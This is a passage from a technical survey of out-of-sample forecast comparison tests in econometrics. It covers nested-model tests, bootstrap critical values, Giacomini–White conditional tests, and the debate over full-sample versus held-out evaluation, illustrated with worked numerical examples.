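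The simple version is still used. *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes a forecasting application that runs the Clark–West test using normal critical values and a standard long-run variance estimate with one lag fewer than the forecast horizon. This is a sensible default for one-step forecasts, but a user who forecasts a year or two ahead with a short evaluation sample can expect false rejections.

### Critical values from the bootstrap

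A bootstrap avoids the limiting distribution by generating artificial data in which the hypothesis is true. In the *fixed regressor bootstrap*, Clark and McCracken keep the predictors at their actual values and replace only the outcomes:

1. Estimate both models on the full sample. Keep the smaller model's fitted values and the larger model's residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, and add the result to the fitted value for the same period. The extra predictors are useless in this artificial series by construction. (For longer horizons, the draws pass through a moving-average model first, so that the artificial errors have the right correlation over time.)
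3. Split the artificial data as before, produce both sets of forecasts and compute the test statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. For a 5% test, reject if the actual statistic is larger than 95% of the artificial ones.

The method works for all four statistics, and Clark and McCracken proved that it is valid in large samples. In their simulations of forecasts four and eight quarters ahead, the actual size of tests with a nominal size of 10% never exceeded 12%. An older alternative also simulates the predictors, using a system of equations in which they do not help to predict the outcome. It performs well too, but nobody had proved that it is valid for forecasts several steps ahead. Computing time was once a reason to prefer the normal approximation, but it hardly matters now for models estimated by least squares. At long horizons, the bootstrap is clearly the better choice.

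### Getting a positive variance back

The variance vanishes because the researcher averages a quantity that is identically zero at the limiting parameters. In 2001, Chao, Corradi and Swanson proposed a test that avoids this problem. It multiplies the smaller model's forecast errors by the extra predictors and checks whether the average product is zero. These products vary even if the predictors are useless, so West's formula applies and the test has a standard chi-squared distribution. In Clark and West's simulations, its median size was 10.7%, close to the target, but its power in the stock-return case was only 6.1%, compared with 19.0% for Clark and West's own test.

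Predictable data revisions can also make the variance $\Omega$ positive even for nested models, because they make $F$ non-zero. $\Omega$ then consists entirely of the term for parameter estimation error. Clark and McCracken show that in this case the standard statistics grow without limit even when the null hypothesis is true, while a version that uses the correct variance is normally distributed. Their simulations suggest that the correction helps but is not always essential, and Clark advises looking at both kinds of test.

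More recent tests keep the MSE comparison but compute one of the two averages differently. Pitarakis (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, compared the two models' MSEs over partly overlapping stretches of the evaluation sample, which discards a few observations. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2023), in *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates*, use all the observations. They split the evaluation sample at a fraction $\mu$, take the simple average of the smaller model's MSEs in the two parts, and subtract the larger model's ordinary MSE. With 100 forecasts and $\mu = 0.4$, the smaller model's first 40 errors get 50% of the weight instead of 40%.

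If the extra predictors are useless, the two models' squared errors are the same series in the limit, but the two averages of that series differ by chance. Multiplied by $P$, the variance of the difference is

$$s^2\,\frac{(1-2\mu)^2}{4\mu(1-\mu)},$$

where $s^2$ is the long-run variance of the squared errors. At $\mu = 0.4$ this is about $0.042\,s^2$. It is zero only at $\mu = 0.5$, where the split average and the ordinary average coincide, so Gonzalo and Pitarakis rule out that value. For any other split, the statistic approaches a standard normal distribution. It also copes with highly persistent predictors, such as interest rates, which the earlier limit theory excluded.

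Gonzalo and Pitarakis extend the same device to large sets of candidate predictors by adding them to the benchmark one at a time, computing a statistic for each, and averaging the results. If every predictor is useless, the statistics all have the same limit, driven by the same benchmark errors, so their average is also normal and the researcher doesn't have to estimate their correlations. Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, applies the split average to the product $\hat e_1\hat e_2$ instead, to give an encompassing test for forecasts several periods ahead. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions with an Application to the novel EA-MD-QD* (2025) adapts both of Pitarakis's approaches to models whose predictors are themselves estimates, extracted from many series.

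The drawback is that the normal distribution comes from noise the researcher adds by weighting the errors unevenly, and $\mu$ controls how much. A split close to one half adds little noise, but the non-normal effects of estimation error are then relatively large, so the normal approximation is less accurate in ordinary samples. Two researchers who choose different splits can also reach different conclusions.

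The test also relies on the error variance having no lasting change during the evaluation period. Suppose the variance is 1.5 in the first 40% of the periods and 1 afterwards, and the extra predictors are useless. With $\mu = 0.4$, the split average is about 1.25 and the ordinary average about 1.20. The larger model appears better by 0.05, which is about two and a half standard errors with 400 forecasts and normal shocks, even though the two forecasts are practically the same. The Clark–West statistic avoids this problem because it compares the two models' errors within each period. For macroeconomic series whose volatility has changed, this seems a good reason to prefer it or a bootstrap.

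### Rejecting the model that forecast better

All of these tests can reject the smaller model even when it has the lower MSE. Clark and West, for example, forecast US output growth one quarter ahead from 1985 to 2004, using an autoregression and a larger model that adds four lags of an index of economic activity. Under the rolling scheme with a 67-quarter window, the autoregression had an MSE of 3.89 and the larger model 3.93. The mean squared gap between the forecasts was a little over 1, so the adjusted difference was strongly positive. With a statistic of 2.07, the test rejected the autoregression at the 5% level.

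To a forecaster, it looks perverse to give up the model that did better. Clark and McCracken's simulations suggest that the problem is common. In these simulations, they set the coefficients on the extra predictors just large enough for the two models to have equal expected MSEs when estimation error is included. At $R = P = 100$, the population-level test, with a nominal size of 10%, rejected the smaller model 29% of the time with one extra predictor and 46% with three. With $P = 300$, the rates were 49% and 76%.

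These rejections are correct by the test's own standard, because the coefficients really were different from zero. They show that the activity index contains information about future growth, which estimation error had obscured. But they do not show which model to use for forecasting. Clark conceded that whether a coefficient is zero "may not be what we want to know". A failure to reject is easier to act on. In the software forum thread *Clark-McCracken test*, Clark advised forecasting with the smaller model if it is the true one. Giacomini and White's test of finite-sample equal accuracy directly addresses the question of which model to use.

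A rejection can still be useful to the forecaster, because averaging the two forecasts can use information from the larger model with only part of its noise. The simple average of two forecasts has an MSE equal to the average of their MSEs minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between the forecasts. For output growth, this is about $3.91 - 0.26 = 3.65$, which is 6% below the autoregression's MSE and 7% below the larger model's.

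## Testing the forecasting method instead of the model: 2006 to 2020

In Clark and West's output example, the larger model contained useful predictors and still forecast slightly worse than the autoregression. A forecaster choosing between them can only use estimated parameters, so knowing which model would forecast better with unlimited data doesn't help much. Giacomini and White built a theory of forecast comparison around this problem. They circulated it in 2003 and published it in *Econometrica* in 2006.

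### The case for testing the method

A good model can forecast badly if its parameters are estimated imprecisely or change over time, and a test that compares models at the limiting values of their parameters can't detect either weakness. If two estimators of the same model converge to the same limits, they are equally accurate under the population-level hypothesis, even if one is much noisier in samples of realistic size. If the smaller of two nested models is correct, the hypothesis is true no matter how many useless parameters the larger one contains. Giacomini and White therefore test the whole forecasting method, including the estimator and the data it uses.

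This also changes the meaning of $R$. In West's theory, $R$ simply results from how the researcher splits the sample. Giacomini and White treat the length of a rolling window as one of the forecaster's decisions, and therefore as part of the method being tested. They expect good forecasters to discard old data, because relations between economic variables are unlikely to be the same now as they were twenty years ago. Since then, statistical agencies have revised their definitions, governments have changed regulations and firms have adopted new technology.

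### What a fixed window does to the theory

West let both the estimation sample size $R$ and the number of forecasts $P$ grow, so that estimation error eventually vanished. Giacomini and White kept $R$ fixed and let only $P$ grow, so the thousandth forecast relies on estimates as noisy as those used for the first.

Suppose an outcome depends weakly on one variable, $y_{t+1} = b\,x_t + u_{t+1}$, where $x$ and $u$ are independent, each with variance 1 and no correlation over time. The smaller model always predicts zero. The larger model estimates $b$ by least squares from the latest $R$ observations, with an error of $a_t$. The loss difference (smaller minus larger) is

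$$d_{t+1} = (b x_t + u_{t+1})^2 - (u_{t+1} - a_t x_t)^2 = (b^2 - a_t^2)\,x_t^2 + 2(b + a_t)\,x_t u_{t+1}.$$

If $b = 0$, every remaining term in this expression involves $a_t$. In West's theory $a_t$ shrinks to zero, so the variance disappears for nested models. With $R$ fixed at 100, the standard deviation stays at about 0.1 for $a_t$ and about 0.2 for the loss difference. The average loss difference over a long evaluation sample is then approximately normal for both nested and non-nested models.

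The argument does not require the parameter estimates to converge, so it also covers Bayesian and non-parametric estimators, which West's theory excludes. It allows the data's behaviour to change over time, although Giacomini and White rule out unit roots.

The unconditional version of their hypothesis is finite-sample equal accuracy, defined earlier as $E[d_{t+1}] = 0$ with the estimated parameters left in the forecasts. The test statistic is the Diebold–Mariano statistic, so researchers who already compute it can keep the same calculation. Only the hypothesis and the conditions under which they trust the normal distribution change.

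### A small effect and three windows

In the example, including $x$ lowers the expected squared error by $b^2$, and estimating its coefficient raises it by about $1/R$. The two methods are equally accurate when $b^2 = 1/R$. Let $b = 0.1$, so that $x$ explains about 1% of the variance of the outcome.

| Window $R$ | Gain from including $x$ | Cost of estimating $b$ | Expected loss difference | Better method |
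|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | Smaller model |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | Neither |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | +0.0075 | Larger model |

Population-level equal accuracy is false in every row because $b$ is not zero. Finite-sample equal accuracy is true only in the middle row, where $R = 100$. In that row, with enough forecasts, a good population-level test should nearly always reject, while a good finite-sample test should reject only at its nominal rate.

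The table also shows that a finite-sample conclusion applies only to the estimation sample size tested. A tie at $R = 100$ is no guide to whether a forecaster should include $x$ when estimating from 400 observations.

### The conditional test and the next forecast

Two methods can tie on average and still take turns at being better, for example if one does well in recessions and the other in expansions. The conditional hypothesis rules this out. It requires that in every period

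$$E[d_{t+1} \mid \mathcal F_t] = 0,$$

where $\mathcal F_t$ is all the information available when the forecasters make their predictions. If it holds, nobody can tell in advance which forecast will be more accurate.

No test can try every possible predictor of the loss difference. The researcher chooses a few variables known at time $t$, called instruments, and collects them in a vector $z_t$. A common choice is a constant and the latest loss difference. For forecasts one period ahead, the test works as follows:

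1. Multiply each loss difference by the instruments from the period before, to get $z_t d_{t+1}$.
2. Average the products over the evaluation sample. Call the result $\bar m$.
3. Estimate their variance matrix $\hat V$ by averaging the products' own squares and cross-products. Covariances between periods are unnecessary, because under the hypothesis nothing known at time $t$ predicts $d_{t+1}$. (For forecasts $\tau$ periods ahead, the researcher adds weighted covariances up to $\tau-1$ periods apart.)
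4. Compute $P\,\bar m'\hat V^{-1}\bar m$ and reject if it exceeds the critical value of a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are instruments.

Suppose $P = 100$, the average loss difference between methods A and B (A minus B) is 0.10, and the average product of the loss difference and its previous value is 0.25. If the two series being averaged each have an estimated variance of 1 and no covariance, the statistic is $100\,(0.10^2 + 0.25^2) = 7.25$. The 5% critical value for two instruments is 5.99, so the test rejects. With the constant as the only instrument, the statistic would be 1.0 and the critical value 3.84, so the test would not reject. B's average advantage could easily be due to chance, but the previous loss difference seems to predict which method will do better.

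When the test rejects, Giacomini and White propose a rule for choosing the next forecast. The researcher regresses the loss differences on the instruments and uses the fitted equation to predict the next difference. In this example, the predicted difference is roughly $0.08 + 0.24\,d_t$. If A's loss in the latest period was lower than B's by 1, the prediction is $0.08 - 0.24 = -0.16$, and the rule is to use A next time even though B has the better average. The researcher can also count how often the rule would have chosen each method over the evaluation sample.

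The choice of instruments affects the test's power. Leaving out a variable that predicts the loss difference can make the test miss a real pattern, and adding irrelevant variables makes a real pattern harder to detect.

### Giacomini and White's evidence

In the 2003 version of the paper, Giacomini and White produced two forecasts from actual US inflation data, a rolling average and a first-order autoregression. They then created artificial outcomes equal to the average of the two forecasts plus random noise, which makes the conditional hypothesis true under squared error. In 10,000 replications for each of 15 combinations of window length and noise, the test's size was close to the intended 10%, though it tended to reject slightly too rarely. They next made the loss difference depend on its own previous value. The test detected this more than half the time once the coefficient on that value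 reached 0.15 to 0.2.

These simulations show that the statistic behaves well when the hypothesis is true, but not that the hypothesis would ever be true in practice, because the artificial outcomes were built from the forecasts, while the forecasters estimated their parameters from a different series.

The application compared ways of forecasting with a very large number of predictors. Giacomini and White used 146 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998 to forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes, at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 months. They tried three methods:

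- a sequential search that drops insignificant predictors;
- "diffusion indexes", which summarize the predictors in a few common factors;
- Bayesian shrinkage, which keeps every predictor but pulls its coefficient towards zero.

For real activity, shrinkage beat a simple autoregression in 11 of 12 comparisons, and diffusion indexes beat it in 7. For prices, the autoregression was hard to beat. The sequential search did worst, and often lost even to a random walk. The search sometimes kept 40 or more predictors, although each window had only about 150 months of data.

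Population-level tests can't answer this kind of question, because shrinkage helps by reducing estimation error. Giacomini and White acknowledged that having so many parameters and so few observations may have put the sequential search at an unfair disadvantage.

### Short windows and long evaluation samples

The theory excludes the recursive scheme because estimation error vanishes as the estimation sample keeps growing. This seriously restricts forecasters who believe old data are still informative and want to use all of them.

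$R$ must also be small relative to $P$, since $P/R$ grows without bound in the theory. In Giacomini and White's application, a window of about 150 months produced a little over 300 one-month forecasts, so $P/R$ was only about 2. The approximation may still work well at that ratio, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

Long estimation windows cause a problem for the unconditional test. Two forecasts made 30 months apart from a 100-month window share 70 months of estimation data, so their losses can be correlated even for one-month-ahead forecasts. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence*, shows that this correlation can last for $R-1$ periods. The estimate of the long-run variance should include all of it, which is impossible if $R$ is larger than $P$.

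McCracken simulated this case with a forecast of zero and a rolling average, setting the true mean so that the two were equally accurate. For one-step forecasts, a 5% test rejected 3% to 7% of the time, or up to 9% with only 25 forecasts. At longer horizons, it rejected up to 20% of the time in small samples. Low power was a bigger problem, because when the forecaster used a different window from the one that made the forecasts equally accurate, the test usually detected the difference less than 20% of the time unless there were 1,000 forecasts.

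### Effects that shrink as the sample grows

Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, found a way to test finite-sample equal accuracy under the recursive scheme. They let $R$ and $P$ grow in proportion, as in their earlier work, so the cost of estimating a coefficient shrinks like $1/R$. To stop the gain from overwhelming the cost, they assume that the true coefficient shrinks too:

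$$b = \frac{\beta_w}{\sqrt R}.$$

The assumption is a mathematical device that keeps gain and loss in balance as the samples grow, so that the limit resembles the actual data. Using it does not require believing that the economy adjusts to the researcher's sample.

In the example with one predictor, the cost at time $t$ is about $1/t$ under the recursive scheme. Over the whole evaluation sample, the expected sum of loss differences is

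$$\sum_{t=R}^{R+P-1}\left(b^2 - \frac1t\right) \;\to\; \pi\beta_w^2 - \ln(1+\pi).$$

The models tie when this is zero. With $R = P = 100$, that happens at $b \approx 0.083$, compared with 0.1 for a rolling window of 100. The tie holds only on average. Until about observation 144, including the estimated coefficient adds more expected error than it removes, and after that the larger model is expected to forecast better. Giacomini and White's hypothesis, by contrast, requires a tie in every period.

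The limiting distribution of MSE-$F$ gains two terms:

$$\text{MSE-}F \;\to\; (2\Gamma_1 - \Gamma_2) + 2\Gamma_3 + \Gamma_4.$$

The bracket is the distribution for useless predictors. $\Gamma_4$ is a constant that measures the gain from including the extra predictors, and $\Gamma_3$ is a normal variable with mean zero that comes from multiplying their effect by new shocks. At a tie, $\Gamma_4$ exactly offsets the average penalty in $\Gamma_2$, so the mean of the statistic is zero rather than negative. Population-level critical values are therefore too small for this hypothesis, which is why population-level tests so often rejected the smaller model in the earlier simulations even though the two models' expected MSEs were equal.

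The distribution depends on unknown features of the data, so Clark and McCracken use a bootstrap. The fixed regressor bootstrap described earlier gives the extra predictors no effect in the artificial data. For the new hypothesis, the bootstrap gives these predictors an effect just large enough to make the models' expected MSEs equal over the evaluation sample. With several extra predictors, many sets of coefficients make the expected MSEs equal, so the method must also specify how to divide the effect among the predictors.

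Clark and McCracken prove that the bootstrap is valid in large samples, find that it has good size and power in simulations, and apply it to forecasts of US stock returns and inflation. Their theory also covers the rolling scheme, with a window that grows along with the evaluation sample. It is narrower than Giacomini and White's in that it applies only to nested linear models estimated by least squares. For a researcher with such models and a moderate $P/R$, it describes the situation better than a theory in which $P/R$ is infinite.

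### The fixed scheme: McCracken's counterexample

Giacomini and White intended their theory to cover both the fixed and rolling schemes, since both estimate the parameters from a limited number of observations. In *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (*Econometrica*, 2020), McCracken reported a counterexample in which the hypothesis is true but the statistic grows without limit. His 2019 paper gives the algebra for this kind of failure under the fixed scheme.

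The earlier series has a constant mean and independent shocks of variance 1. When the true mean is 0.1, a forecaster who always predicts zero has the same expected squared error as one who predicts the average of the first 100 observations, so unconditional finite-sample equal accuracy holds. If that average turns out to be 0.15, the second forecaster is wrong about the mean by 0.05 in every period, and the first by 0.1. Over a long evaluation sample, the loss difference (first minus second) then averages $0.01 - 0.0025 = 0.0075$ rather than zero.

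The expected difference is zero only as an average over all the estimation samples that could have occurred. Under the fixed scheme, the researcher sees just one of them, and collecting more forecasts does not provide another. If the researcher uses the ordinary variance of the loss differences and the shocks are normal, the test statistic has the same absolute value as a normal variable with mean $\sqrt{P/R}/2$ and variance $1 + P/(4R)$. For long evaluation samples, a 5% test therefore rejects this true hypothesis at the following rates:

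| $P/R$ | 1 | 4 | 40 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 11% | 27% | 70% | 94% |

The loss difference in this example is covariance stationary, so the example also contradicts Diebold's claim that covariance stationarity is enough for the test to work. Loss differences at distant dates remain related because they share the same estimation error. McCracken traces the mistake in Giacomini and White's proof to a lemma about functions of a limited number of recent observations. The lemma does not cover the fixed scheme, where the estimation data get older with each forecast.

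The counterexample is decisive, but only for the unconditional finite-sample hypothesis under the fixed scheme. Under the rolling scheme, new observations replace old ones, so loss differences far apart in time become unrelated and their average is still approximately normal. West's theory for limiting parameters is also unaffected. A researcher interested only in the recorded forecasts would call these rejections correct, because a constant prediction of 0.15 is better than a prediction of zero when the mean is 0.1.

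### Can the conditional hypothesis be true?

Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, challenged the conditional hypothesis itself. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two forecasts of $y$. Under squared error, the loss difference is

$$(y - f_1)^2 - (y - f_2)^2 = (f_2 - f_1)(2y - f_1 - f_2).$$

The forecasters know $f_1$ and $f_2$ when they make their predictions, so the expected difference at that moment is $(f_2 - f_1)\,(2E[y \mid \mathcal F_t] - f_1 - f_2)$. If the forecasts differ, it is zero only when

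$$E[y \mid \mathcal F_t] = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{2}.$$

If the two forecasts of inflation are 2% and 4%, the best possible forecast must be exactly 3%. If they are 2% and 3% in the next quarter, it must be 2.5%. When the forecasts rely on estimated parameters, inflation would have to follow the errors in those estimates. Giacomini and White's 2003 paper contains the same condition, which they used to construct their simulations. Zhu and Timmermann showed how demanding it is.

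They also proved that the hypothesis fails for any two differing rolling-window forecasts if the best forecast depends on data older than the window. This happens in many standard time-series models, including those with moving-average terms. In the first version of their paper, from June 2020, they concluded that the hypothesis "cannot be valid" under a rolling window.

That claim was too strong, because in December 2020 McCracken constructed a case where the hypothesis does hold, in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power*. One forecaster predicts zero and the other predicts the average of the latest $R$ observations, while the true expected value is always half that average. McCracken called such examples "strange and very unlikely to ever exist in economic data". McCracken also objected that if one bank's forecasts satisfy the hypothesis against those of each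 of two other banks, those two banks must always issue identical forecasts.

Zhu and Timmermann are more cautious in the August 2022 version of their paper. They write that the condition fails in many situations, give two examples where it holds, and state that the result doesn't apply to the unconditional hypothesis.

A hypothesis that is almost certainly false can still be worth testing if the test shows which variables predict the loss difference. In McCracken's simulations of the conditional test, size was good for one-step forecasts, but power was generally well below 25% with up to 175 forecasts, so a failure to reject is poor evidence that two methods are equally good at all times. McCracken also found that the variance estimate must allow for changing variance when the latest loss difference is an instrument. Without this, a 5% test rejected 16% to 19% of the time even with 1,000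 forecasts.

Zhu and Timmermann proposed a different test of the same hypothesis. If the best forecast is the average of the two, nothing known in advance should predict the average's errors. They compared a constant with a fourth-order autoregression for US inflation and output growth, using ten-year rolling windows. With the previous error of the averaged forecast as the instrument, their statistic was 4.56 for inflation and 2.27 for output growth, both significant at the 5% level. Giacomini and White's test gave 1.45 and 0.24. The new test can be more powerful, but a rejection shows only that the average could be improved, not which of the two forecasts to use.

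### Skewed shocks and the unconditional test

If a researcher runs the conditional test with only a constant as the instrument and interprets the result as a test of average accuracy, the variance estimate in step 3 is unreliable. It leaves out correlation over time, which rolling windows create when the methods are equally accurate only on average.

Zhu and Timmermann simulated a comparison between a forecast of zero and a rolling average of 10 observations. The two forecasts were equally accurate on average, and the shocks had a long negative tail. The table gives rejection rates for 5% tests. Skewness measures how lopsided the shocks are and is zero for a symmetric distribution.

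| Skewness of shocks | $P$ | No correction for correlation | Standard long-run variance | Two-block test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | 200 | 5.3% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| −6.2 | 200 | 17.1% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| −33 | 200 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| −33 | 20,000 | 56.2% | 22.2% | 6.1% |

The distortions are severe only when the shocks are extremely skewed, more skewed than those in most macroeconomic series. With moderate skewness, the usual tests do reasonably well.

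Zhu and Timmermann recommend the test in the last column, which divides the evaluation sample into blocks and treats the block averages as independent observations. With two blocks whose average loss differences are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the statistic is

$$\frac{d_1 + d_2}{|d_1 - d_2|},$$

and the 5% critical value, from Student's $t$ distribution with one degree of freedom, is 12.7. Averages of 0.10 and 0.12 give a statistic of 11, so the test fails to reject even though the two halves of the sample agree closely. Good size with two blocks therefore comes at a high price in power. More blocks would lower the critical value, but the blocks must stay long enough to be nearly independent. For less skewed data, the fixed-smoothing tests in Shin and Schor's software look like a better choice.

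## Whether to hold data out, and where to cut: 2005 to 2017

For nested models, equal accuracy at the population level means that the larger model's extra coefficients are zero. An ordinary $t$-test or $F$-test on the whole series tests the same hypothesis. In the 2000s, econometricians began to ask what researchers gained by testing it with forecasts of held-out data instead.

### The case against held-out tests

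Applied researchers often found that a predictor was significant in the full sample but did not improve forecasts of held-out data. Many dismissed the full-sample result as spurious. In *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2002, published in *Econometric Reviews* in 2005), Inoue and Kilian suggested that the held-out test might instead have had too little power to detect a real effect.

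The main threat to the reliability of a full-sample test is specification search, where a researcher tries many predictors and reports only the best one. With ten unrelated, useless predictors, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 40%. Overfitting alone doesn't make the test unreliable, because the critical values of $t$-tests and $F$-tests already allow for the better fit that useless predictors produce. A 5% test still rejects a true hypothesis 5% of the time.

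Inoue and Kilian pointed out that holding data out does not prevent this. A researcher who has computed the held-out errors can still try another predictor and compute the errors again. The 40% figure applies to any test with a size of 5%, whichever data it uses. The remedy for both kinds of test is to compare the largest statistic among all the candidates with critical values for the largest of that many statistics. In the published version, Inoue and Kilian also argued that neither misspecified dynamics nor unmodelled structural change under the null hypothesis explains why full-sample tests reject more often.

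If full-sample and held-out tests both have the correct size, the choice between them depends on power. Inoue and Kilian compared their power in large samples, with $P/R$ between about 0.4 and 2.3. With a single candidate predictor, the full-sample test was more powerful than every held-out test at every split and effect size. The advantage was larger for a one-sided $t$-test, which a researcher can use when economic theory predicts the sign of the coefficient. With two candidates and corrected critical values, the one-sided test was still the most powerful, but recursive held-out tests sometimes had more power than the two-sided $F$-test.

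### A difference between two Wald statistics

Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, showed where the power goes under the recursive scheme. A Wald statistic measures how far estimated coefficients are from zero relative to their sampling error. For a single coefficient it is the square of the $t$-statistic. Let $W_{R+P}$ be the Wald statistic for the extra coefficients in the full sample and $W_R$ the one in the estimation sample. If the errors are simple in the earlier sense, then in large samples

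$$\text{MSE-}F \approx W_{R+P} - W_R - k_w\ln(1+\pi).$$

The held-out comparison subtracts the evidence in the estimation sample from the evidence in the full sample. The last term is the usual penalty for estimating $k_w$ extra parameters.

The constant-mean example shows how hundreds of separate forecasts can reduce to two statistics. Let $m_t$ be the average of the first $t$ observations and $e_t = y_t - m_{t-1}$ the error from using the previous average as a forecast. The formula for updating an average implies that

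$$y_t^2 - e_t^2 = \left[t\,m_t^2 - (t-1)\,m_{t-1}^2\right] - \frac{e_t^2}{t}.$$

The left side is the loss difference between a forecast of zero and the estimated mean. When these differences are added up over the evaluation sample, each bracket cancels part of the next, which leaves

$$(R+P)\,m_{R+P}^2 - R\,m_R^2 - \sum_{t=R+1}^{R+P}\frac{e_t^2}{t}.$$

If the shocks have variance 1, the first two terms are the Wald statistics and the sum is close to $\ln(1+\pi)$. The approximation also works well in more realistic models. In Hansen and Timmermann's simulations with 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides of their formula was between 0.93 and 0.98.

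Suppose that 200 observations average 0.20 and that the first 100 average 0.25. The full-sample Wald statistic is $200 \times 0.20^2 = 8.0$, well above the 5% critical value of 3.84. The estimation-sample statistic is $100 \times 0.25^2 = 6.25$, so MSE-$F$ is about $8.0 - 6.25 - 0.69 = 1.06$. Its 5% critical value is about 1.56, so the held-out test does not reject. The average is positive in both halves, but MSE-$F$ subtracts the estimation-sample statistic, so the strong evidence in the first half counts against the larger model.

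The next table shows the loss of power when the true mean is large enough for a two-sided full-sample test to detect it 80% of the time. The figures are for 5% tests with one extra parameter and follow from the limiting distribution of MSE-$F$.

| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Held-out, $P/R = 1/3$ | about 51% |
| Held-out, $P/R = 1$ | about 62% |
| Held-out, $P/R = 3$ | about 71% |
| Full sample | 80% |

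Hansen and Timmermann calculated that using $P/R = 1/3$ instead of 3 reduces power as much as discarding 42% of the sample. They added that the full-sample test is easier to adapt to errors with changing variance, since it needs only a different variance estimate, while MSE-$F$ needs new critical values. In a blog post about an earlier version of these results, Diebold (2013) concluded that held-out model comparison "comes at high cost (power reduction) and delivers no extra benefit".

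### Diebold's case for the full sample

Diebold developed this view in his 2015 retrospective on the Diebold–Mariano test. He argued that a researcher who has the models, and not just their forecasts, should compare them on all the data. For two nested linear models with normal errors, the standard $F$-test is the most powerful test available, and it uses the whole sample. A Bayesian comparison also uses all the data, because it weighs each model by the probability of the full sample under that model.

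With many models, a researcher can use an information criterion, which adjusts the in-sample MSE upwards to offset overfitting. For a linear regression with $k$ coefficients, $T$ observations and normal errors, the two best-known criteria are equivalent to

$$\text{AIC} = e^{2k/T}\times \text{MSE}, \qquad \text{SIC} = T^{k/T}\times \text{MSE},$$

and the researcher picks the model with the smallest value. (The initials stand for the Akaike and Schwarz information criteria.)

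The earlier regression with four coefficients and 50 observations had an expected sum of squared errors of 46 in-sample and 54 on new data. Multiplying 46 by the AIC factor, $e^{8/50} \approx 1.17$, gives about 54, so in this stable setting the AIC recovers the expected out-of-sample loss without holding out any data. This includes the loss added by estimating the parameters, so full-sample methods can address more than questions about limiting parameter values. The SIC factor is about 1.37, which penalizes larger models more heavily.

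Diebold considered whether held-out selection could match these criteria. Choosing the model with the lowest recursive held-out MSE eventually selects the true model if it is among the candidates. But the SIC has the same property, takes less computing and uses all the data, so Diebold expected it to do better in finite samples.

Diebold still recommended held-out comparison for one purpose, studying how models performed in particular historical episodes, once a full-sample comparison had established which model was better. In one example, Rapach and co-authors used held-out forecasts to argue that stock returns were predictable in recessions but not in expansions.

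### The cost of splitting when choosing a model

A forecaster often wants to choose a model and use it, without testing any hypothesis. Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, studied how much a sample split costs in this case. They assumed that the predictors' coefficients are small enough, relative to their sampling error, that no method can reliably tell which ones to include. They then compared three ways of choosing:

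- AIC on the full sample.
- The lowest held-out MSE, using recursive forecasts of the second half of the data. The forecaster then re-estimates the chosen model on the full sample.
- AIC on the first half of the data, with the chosen model estimated only on the second half.

The table gives the expected increase in MSE due to choosing and estimating the model, multiplied by the number of observations. The shocks have variance 1, and Hirano and Wright averaged the results over true coefficients up to six standard errors from zero.

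| Method | One candidate predictor | Three candidate predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Include every predictor | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| AIC on the full sample | 1.16 | 3.29 |
| Lowest held-out MSE | 1.75 | 4.54 |
| Choose on one half, estimate on the other | 2.43 | 7.05 |
| Lowest held-out MSE, with bagging | 1.12 | 3.26 |
| Choose on one half, estimate on the other, with bagging | 1.40 | 3.78 |

Held-out selection did clearly worse than AIC, but the effect on the forecasts was small. With 100 observations and one candidate, the MSE was about 1.018 with held-out selection and 1.012 with AIC.

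The loss arises because held-out MSE depends on the order of the observations, so two series with the same full-sample estimates can lead to different choices of model. In a stable relationship, those estimates already contain all the information about the coefficients. Hirano and Wright proved that in large samples the dependence on order is pure noise.

Bagging can average out this kind of noise. The forecaster draws many artificial samples from the data with replacement, repeats the selection and estimation on each, and averages the resulting coefficients. The last two rows of the table show that this removes most of the loss. Hirano and Wright also proposed a simulation method that, in large samples, never makes held-out selection less accurate. When only one of several candidates was useful, selecting on one half of the data and estimating on the other, with bagging, could beat AIC whatever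 the size of the useful coefficient.

Most of the loss therefore comes from relying on a single split. Diebold (2017) welcomed the paper for making the 2015 article's argument more precise, and singled out this improvement as a constructive result. Hirano and Wright acknowledged that held-out selection can imitate a forecaster who uses only the data available at each date, while neither averaging method can.

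### Replies in defence of holding data out

All these results favour the full sample when the relationship is stable. One argument for holding data out is that economic relationships often change. Suppose a series has a mean of 0.4 for 100 periods and a mean of zero for the next 100, with shocks of variance 1. A full-sample test of a zero mean rejects about 80% of the time. A forecaster who estimated the mean on the first half and used it to forecast the second would have an expected squared error of about 1.17, compared with 1.00 for a forecast of zero.

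Inoue and Kilian considered the full-sample rejection in such a case correct. A predictor that is useless throughout has a coefficient that stays at zero, so if the coefficient changes, the predictor must have worked at some time. They cited a result of Clark and McCracken that, in a large enough sample, the $F$-test detects an effect present in only part of the data, while held-out tests may miss it. An exception is a coefficient that switches sign halfway through, so that the two effects cancel. This answers the claim that full-sample tests find predictability where there was none, but a forecaster wants to know whether a method still works, which the full-sample test does not address. Changing relationships are therefore a reason to hold data out when testing finite-sample equal accuracy, with the later period as the evaluation sample, but not when testing whether a coefficient was always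 zero.

Instability sometimes favours held-out methods only slightly. In one of Hirano and Wright's simulations, the coefficient drifted while the forecaster treated it as constant. Choosing by held-out MSE gave slightly better forecasts than AIC at every speed of drift. It also did slightly better when the true coefficient was zero throughout, so drift can't explain the whole advantage.

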